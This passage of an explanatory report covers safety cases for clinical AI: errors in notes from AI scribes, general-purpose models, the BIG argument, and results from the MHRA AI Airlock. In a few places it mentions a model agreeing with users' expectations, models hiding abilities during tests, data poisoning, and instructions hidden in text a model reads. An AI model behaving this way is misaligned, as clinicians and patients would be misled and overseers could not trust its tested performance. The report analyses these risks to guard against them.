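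Clinicians also make errors when they write their own notes, so an AI scribe that makes errors may still be an improvement. The evidence review *For the record* finds that AI-generated notes score well for organisation and thoroughness, and that reviewers often prefer them. But readers may be less likely to question a wrong drug in a well-organised note than in a messy one. Approval rates were highest when clinicians and the AI wrote the note together, which at least keeps the clinician thinking about the content.

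Organisations can measure the catch rate by putting known errors into practice notes and counting the errors that clinicians find. They should do this in a training copy of the system, since the London case shows how easily the wrong version gets filed. To check real notes, an auditor needs the recording or a reliable transcript, because a note with a missing warning can look complete. NHS England suggests asking suppliers how long they keep recordings and transcripts. If the supplier deletes both as soon as the clinician approves the note, the auditor can no longer tell what the clinician missed.

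Healthwatch wants patients to know when a scribe is in use and to receive their notes to check. Patients were in the room, so they know whether anyone mentioned Prozac. Their check is independent of the clinician's, unlike a second review by the same tired doctor. It will work less well for people who are very ill, read little English or do not recognise the medical terms. An NHS employee told Nolan that many elderly or less literate patients might never learn of an error. A safety case can count patients' checks as an extra chance to catch mistakes, but the organisation should first show that its own review works without them.

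## General-purpose models with no fixed clinical purpose

An AI scribe drafts notes, so a safety team knows roughly what to test. A general-purpose language model such as ChatGPT can draft a discharge letter, suggest a dose, comment on a rash or translate a leaflet, although its developers did not build it specifically for any of these tasks. A safety case has to cover a specific use in a specific setting, but a general-purpose model comes with no specified use or setting. The supplier may also change the model without telling the hospital.

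Clinicians often use these models without local approval. EKFZ for Digital Health's *Large Language Models in Medicine* (2026), which summarises a review in *Nature* by researchers at the Dresden institute and elsewhere, describes "shadow use" in clinical work, frequently without official safeguards. Hospitals can hardly count this use, because a question that a doctor types into a private phone leaves no trace in hospital records. One measure of developers' interest is that generative AI featured in 31% of applications to the AI Airlock pilot, according to MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Pilot Programme Report* (2025).

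The *Nature* review covers risks from attackers, from the model and from the way people use it. Attackers can tamper with training data or hide instructions in text the model reads. The model can make up plausible information, or fit its answer too closely to what the user seems to expect. Confident answers can encourage automation bias, and answers can become less reliable in long conversations. Some of these risks make each other worse. If a doctor asks whether a patient's chest pain is just indigestion, a model that leans towards the user's view may agree, and the doctor then has what looks like a second opinion. A safety case that relies on doctors to catch the model's mistakes usually assumes that doctors and the model make mistakes independently.

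### The BIG argument

Most safety cases for general-purpose models deal with catastrophic risks, such as a model helping somebody build a biological weapon. Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, call this upstream work, because it examines the model before anyone has chosen a use for it. Downstream work examines a particular system in a particular setting, as the earlier safety cases for sepsis treatment and retinal scans did. The paper proposes joining the two in a balanced, integrated and grounded (BIG) argument.

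A balanced argument covers safety together with privacy, fairness and people's freedom to make their own decisions, and justifies any trade-off between them. The argument must also be integrated, with its ethical, clinical and technical claims connected so that the team revises the others when one changes. In the sepsis work, for example, a clinical concern about sudden dose changes led to a penalty in the model's training. A grounded argument starts from hazards and the setting, as safety engineers have done for decades, and requires more evidence where the risk is higher. An accuracy figure then counts as evidence only if the team can connect it to a hazard.

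The complete safety case has four kinds of argument:

| Argument | What the team argues | What it builds on |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics | People share the benefits, the remaining risks and the limits on their autonomy fairly | PRAISE, a York method based on the principles of medical ethics |
| System | The whole system, including its users, is safe enough throughout its life | SACE, a York method for autonomous systems in complex settings |
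| Purpose-specific model | A model for one task meets its safety requirements | AMLAS |
| General-purpose model | The model's capabilities do not cause unacceptable outcomes | Early templates for frontier AI |

The ethics argument rests on one or more system arguments, and each of those rests on an argument about a model. When a product adapts a general model to one task, the team can link both kinds of model argument, general-purpose and purpose-specific. One such adaptation is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software finds relevant passages in trusted documents and the model answers from them. Habli and colleagues suggest that teams could justify RAG in the purpose-specific argument.

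The system argument must cover use both inside and outside the intended operating context, and the context must describe how people really work. Habli and colleagues give the example of intravenous drugs in intensive care. The written procedure requires nurses to wait for a prescription, but in an emergency a doctor may ask for the drug at once and write the prescription later. Software that required an electronic prescription first would hinder this.

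### An illustration: a hospital question-answering assistant

Habli and colleagues do not work through an example of a language model in clinical use, but a hypothetical one can show what their structure would require. A hospital wants an assistant that answers doctors' questions from the hospital's guidelines. A doctor asks it for the usual dose of gentamicin, an antibiotic that can damage the kidneys, for a patient whose kidneys already work poorly. The hazard is that the assistant gives the standard dose without a warning and the doctor prescribes it.

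| Argument | Claim about this hazard | Possible evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics | Patients with kidney disease do not carry extra risk so that staff can save time | Separate error rates for these patients; discussion with patient representatives |
| System | The doctor learns of the kidney limit before prescribing | A trial with simulated patients; a pharmacist's check |
| Purpose-specific model | The answer states the limit whenever the guideline has one | No omissions in 300 relevant test questions |
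| General-purpose model | The model keeps to the documents it receives and ignores instructions hidden in them | The supplier's tests, repeated by the product maker |

Suppose that one gentamicin patient in ten has poor kidney function. An assistant that always gave the standard dose would be right for 90% of patients but wrong for all those with poor kidney function, who most need the warning. The ethics claim requires the team to assess that group separately, so the test needs enough questions about it. Of 300 randomly chosen gentamicin questions, only about 30 would involve poor kidney function, so a perfect score would still allow an omission rate of up to 10% (3/30) in that group. With 300 questions about these patients, the limit falls to 1%.

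Having to balance safety against privacy can also make the safety engineer's work harder. A full log of questions and answers would help the hospital find failures, but it would contain details about patients. Doctors might also avoid asking a logged system about things they feel they ought to know, or ask a chatbot on their phones instead. The hospital has to decide who may read the log and how long to keep it, and the safety case should record what the hospital gave up.

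None of this makes the list of hazards complete. Habli and colleagues attach a separate confidence argument to the list, covering how the team generated, reviewed and updated it. This argument describes a search for hazards, so it has the same weakness as such descriptions had for the penicillin alert. The weakness is worse here because doctors decide what to ask the assistant, whereas the alert answered only one question.

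### Dangerous abilities and missing ones

For the general-purpose model, Habli and colleagues adapt a template by Joshua Clymer and colleagues. For each of the model's capabilities, the team argues either that it cannot cause an unacceptable outcome or that controls reduce the risk enough. The controls include training the model to behave well and having other, trusted AI systems monitor it.

Arguing that a model is safe because it lacks certain abilities suits risks such as pathogen design, but in a hospital a missing ability can itself be dangerous, as when a model cannot adjust a dose for kidney function. A supplier could make the upstream argument in full without testing the model on any prescriptions.

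Habli and colleagues give the pre-release testing of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an earlier Anthropic model, as an example of evidence. British and American government institutes tested its biological and cyber capabilities, its ability to develop software and AI, and its safeguards, which people could sometimes get around. A hospital would want to know about the safeguards, but the other results would be little help in judging whether the model reads a guideline correctly.

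The template also needs a list of capabilities, but developers discover many capabilities only after training, so this list is as open-ended as the hazard list. Habli and colleagues say that research on such arguments is at an early stage and that nobody has yet scrutinised it independently. They propose having upstream teams test for behaviour that is worrying in any setting, such as hiding abilities during tests, and assessing safety once someone has chosen a use.

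### Reusable templates and explanations

Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Constructing Safety Cases for AI Systems*, offer building blocks instead of one overall structure. The group, at Australia's national science agency, reviewed 112 studies and sorted their claims, arguments and evidence into types. A hospital could use several types of claim for its assistant:

- A constrained claim holds only within limits, for example that the assistant is safe for questions from authorised staff about adult inpatients.
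- A capability-limited claim says that the system cannot do something, for example that it cannot place an order in the patient's record.
- A marginal claim compares, for example by saying that the new version is at least as safe as the old one.

The capability-limited claim is the easiest to support, because an engineer can check the assistant's permissions without predicting what the model might write. It covers only part of the risk, since a doctor can still place an order based on a bad answer.

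Templates save work, but they can make a poor argument look finished. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, a new model does as well as ChatGPT and Gemini on safety benchmarks and is "therefore" considered safe and acceptable. That conclusion follows only if ChatGPT and Gemini are safe for the same use, which their popularity does not establish. Lee and colleagues do say that confidence depends on how well the tests represent real conditions. By their classification, about 40 of the studies explicitly draw on testing and only 17 on data from real operation, so there are fewer examples to copy for the evidence that hospitals most need.

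Gigiu (2025), in *Embedding Explainable AI in NHS Clinical Safety*, addresses the smaller problem of what to write in the NHS documents. The two NHS standards do not define how a team should record evidence about a model's reasoning. Gigiu's Explainability-Enabled Clinical Safety Framework adds this evidence at five points: hazard identification, validation, clinical evaluation, risk control and monitoring after release. It requires no new documents, which is an advantage for safety officers who already have too much paperwork.

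In Gigiu's simulated example, an analysis of a sepsis warning model shows that it relies too heavily on age and white blood cell count and too little on lactate and breathing rate. The team records a new hazard, that the model may miss unusual cases, then retrains the model and checks it again. The explanation was useful because it revealed a failure mode before any patient was involved.

It is less clear what would do the same job for a language model. Gigiu suggests tracing each statement to its source, showing which words most influenced the output, and summarising the model's intermediate reasoning. Tracing is the most valuable of these for a guideline assistant, because a doctor can read the source passage. The reasoning in a summary may not have influenced the answer, and the same is true of reasons that a model writes after its recommendation. Gigiu accepts that explanations can be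 unstable or incomplete and wants them to support other tests, not replace them. Gigiu also sensibly advises beginning with lower-risk uses, but counts triage tools among them, even though a triage mistake can send an urgent patient home.

These frameworks have had little practical testing as safety cases for clinical language models. York researchers have applied parts of the BIG argument, such as AMLAS, to real clinical models, but Habli and colleagues themselves call for case studies of actual AI systems. Lee and colleagues tried their templates on a government system for evaluating tenders. Gigiu's framework has not been tried in a working NHS setting.

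### Two products in the AI Airlock

The AI Airlock has tested real products, though not complete safety cases. One product in the pilot was AutoMedica's SmartGuideline, which answers medical questions using guidelines from NICE, England's national guidance body. The MHRA reports that in an experiment with 436 questions, SmartGuideline produced no hallucinations with RAG switched on, while a baseline model produced 23. It also gave very similar answers when testers repeated a question.

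The difference is far too large to be chance, and the MHRA reasonably recommends that guidance encourage techniques like this. By the rule of three, the result still allows a hallucination rate of up to about 0.7% (3/436), or about seven a week in a hospital whose doctors ask 1,000 questions a week. More importantly, an answer without hallucinations can still be dangerous, for example if the software retrieves the guideline for the wrong condition or leaves out the paragraph on kidney function. Consistent answers make testing more informative, because a tested answer is a better guide to later ones, but they also mean that a mistake will reach every doctor who asks the same question.

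The experiment took place in a virtual setting, so it gives no evidence about what doctors do with the answers. The MHRA expects some hallucinations to be too rare to appear before release, so it stresses reporting after release. It also found that users and manufacturers underuse the existing reporting schemes.

The second phase tested whether a language model stays within its stated purpose. Tortus, the company behind the study of errors in generated notes, makes a scribe that should document consultations without influencing clinical decisions. The MHRA reports out-of-scope content in about 39% of notes from real consultations without active guardrails, and in 20% with them. MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Case Study Report* (2026), in which Tortus describes its own tests, also gives figures for small chunks of text:

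| Setting | Chunks with drift, without the hallucination filter | With the filter | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtual | 2.2% | 0.3% | 86% |
| Real consultations | 2.9% | 1.3% | 55% |

A drift rate of 2.9% per chunk is compatible with 39% of notes containing at least one drifted chunk, if a note has about 17 chunks and each drifts independently (1 − 0.971¹⁷). Under the same assumptions, the filtered rate of 1.3% per chunk gives 20% of notes. As with the earlier errors in generated notes, the figures per note belong in the safety case, because the figures per chunk make drift sound much rarer.

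The filter also removed a smaller share of the drift in real use. A second guardrail, which blocks improper instructions that users type into a box, worked well in virtual tests where such instructions were common. It had no significant effect in real use, because clinicians rarely tried to misuse the scribe and the model drifted for other reasons.

### What supplier, maker and hospital can each know

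Three organisations usually stand behind a clinical assistant. One trains the general model, another builds a product around it, and the hospital uses the product. Each has evidence that the other two lack:

| | Model supplier | Product maker | Hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can know | How it trained the model, how the bare model performs, when it changes | The prompt, the retrieval system, the guardrails, how the whole product performs | Its patients, staff and local guidelines, and what goes wrong on the wards |
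| Usually cannot know | Which patients the answers will affect | What the training data contain, or how tired the users are | Why the model produced an answer |
| Claims it can best support | This version has the properties we describe, and we will announce changes | The product meets its safety requirements for a stated use | Staff use it as intended, and the local controls work |

The maker has the most awkward position under the NHS standards, because DCB0129 requires it to argue for the safety of a product whose most important part, the model, belongs to another company. Much of what the maker knows about the model comes from a system card, the supplier's description of its tests, limits and safeguards.

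A system card can establish which version of a model the supplier tested and which tests it used. The product's maker can also use the card to add missing hazards to the hazard log. If the card reports that the model tends to agree with users, the maker should assume that the product does too until tests show otherwise. A good score, such as 95% on medical examination questions, is weaker evidence about the product. The product has a different prompt, answers from local guidelines and receives hurried questions full of abbreviations, so its own score could be higher or lower. A system card cannot support a claim that doctors on a particular ward notice wrong answers.

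Only the hospital can get that last kind of evidence, however long the maker repeats its tests. In the AI Airlock pilot, a monitoring project reviewed 180 reports at two hospital sites and found a pattern of over-reliance on the software at one of them. Tiredness, time pressure, distraction and experience all contributed.

In shadow use, there is no maker, and the hospital does not know that it is a user. The doctor writes the prompt and is the only one who checks the answer. EKFZ for Digital Health reports that the *Nature* review recommends local teams to oversee AI and central units to detect incidents across institutions. A local team could at least find out what doctors use chatbots for, provided it does not punish those who admit to using them.

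### When the model changes

Lee and colleagues point out that when a product depends on another company's model, the tested configuration may not stay fixed. The product's maker can ask for a contract that keeps one version available for a set period, which delays the problem until the supplier withdraws that version.

For the hospital assistant, a new model would affect the safety case as follows:

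| Claim | After a change of model |
|---|---|
| Answers agree with the guidelines and include important warnings | Reopen, with a full test |
| The assistant declines questions outside its approved use | Reopen, because the new model may answer what the old one refused |
| Doctors notice wrong answers | Reopen, because the mistakes may be of a new kind or sound more convincing |
| The software finds the right guideline | Keep only if the search does not use the model |
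| The guidelines are correct and current | Keep |
| Staff can manage without the assistant | Keep, but check again as they come to rely on it |

A change to the prompt or guardrails needs much the same treatment. Gigiu warns that such changes can alter a model's stated reasons without visibly affecting its accuracy, and so wants teams to keep numbered versions of the prompt and guardrails.

A lower error count is not enough to support the marginal claim that the new version is at least as safe as the old one. Suppose a maker tests both on the same 500 questions, and the old version gets 15 wrong and the new one 10. The new version has corrected 12 old mistakes and made 7 new ones. A difference of 12 against 7 could easily be due to chance, and one of the new mistakes could be a fatal dose. The maker should have clinicians read every answer that changed from right to wrong. Anything doctors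 have learned about the old version's weaknesses is also now out of date.

Change control plans, described in the section on regulation, help only partly. A maker can promise in advance to keep changes to its own prompt within certain limits, but it can't promise anything about a supplier's next model. Participants in the second phase of the AI Airlock told the MHRA that outside models can alter a product's behaviour in ways that are hard to trace to any single change. The practical response is to run a fixed set of questions every day, several times each because answers vary, and to treat an unexplained shift in the answers as a new version. These daily questions have the same gap as the fixed tests in a change control plan.

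### One approved use or many functions

Safety engineers have good reason to prefer a narrow approved use, because it gives them a context in which to look for hazards and a limited set of questions to test. SmartGuideline shows how well a model can do when its makers restrict it to one set of documents. The British rules also encourage a narrow use, since a product's class and the evidence it needs depend on its intended purpose.

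It is hard to keep the model within that purpose. The Tortus scribe had a narrow purpose, and a fifth of its notes still went beyond it with the guardrails on. The MHRA notes that disclaimers do not prevent this. A label such as "for guideline questions only" is therefore almost no evidence that the assistant will stay in scope, and the safety case needs a measured rate of out-of-scope answers. Restriction also carries a risk, because a doctor who is refused help with a dose at night may ask a chatbot that has never been assessed for clinical hazards.

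The alternative is to allow a broad tool but make a separate safety claim for each function, such as finding guidelines, drafting letters or checking doses. The BIG argument allows this because one safety case can contain several system and model arguments. A hospital can then accept the useful functions without waiting for the difficult ones.

Functions that are safe separately may not be safe together. In the AI Airlock, the weight-loss company Numan presented a set of features that each looked low-risk, but experts thought the product looked like a medical device once it combined reviewed blood results, a long memory of the patient and personalised advice. Even ten functions make 45 pairs to consider. Suppose one function summarises the record and leaves out an allergy, and another suggests treatment from the summary. Testing the second function with accurate summaries would not reveal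 the problem.

It is better to make the safety case one function at a time, with all other functions switched off at first. The hospital might begin with guideline questions, block dose calculations, and refer doctors who ask for one to the on-call pharmacist. The team would use the log of blocked questions to see which function staff need next, then test it together with the existing ones before turning it on. The hospital would never claim that the assistant is safe for every clinical question, because that claim would have to rest almost entirely on doctors catching the mistakes, and at Penda clinicians followed more than half of the harmful advice.
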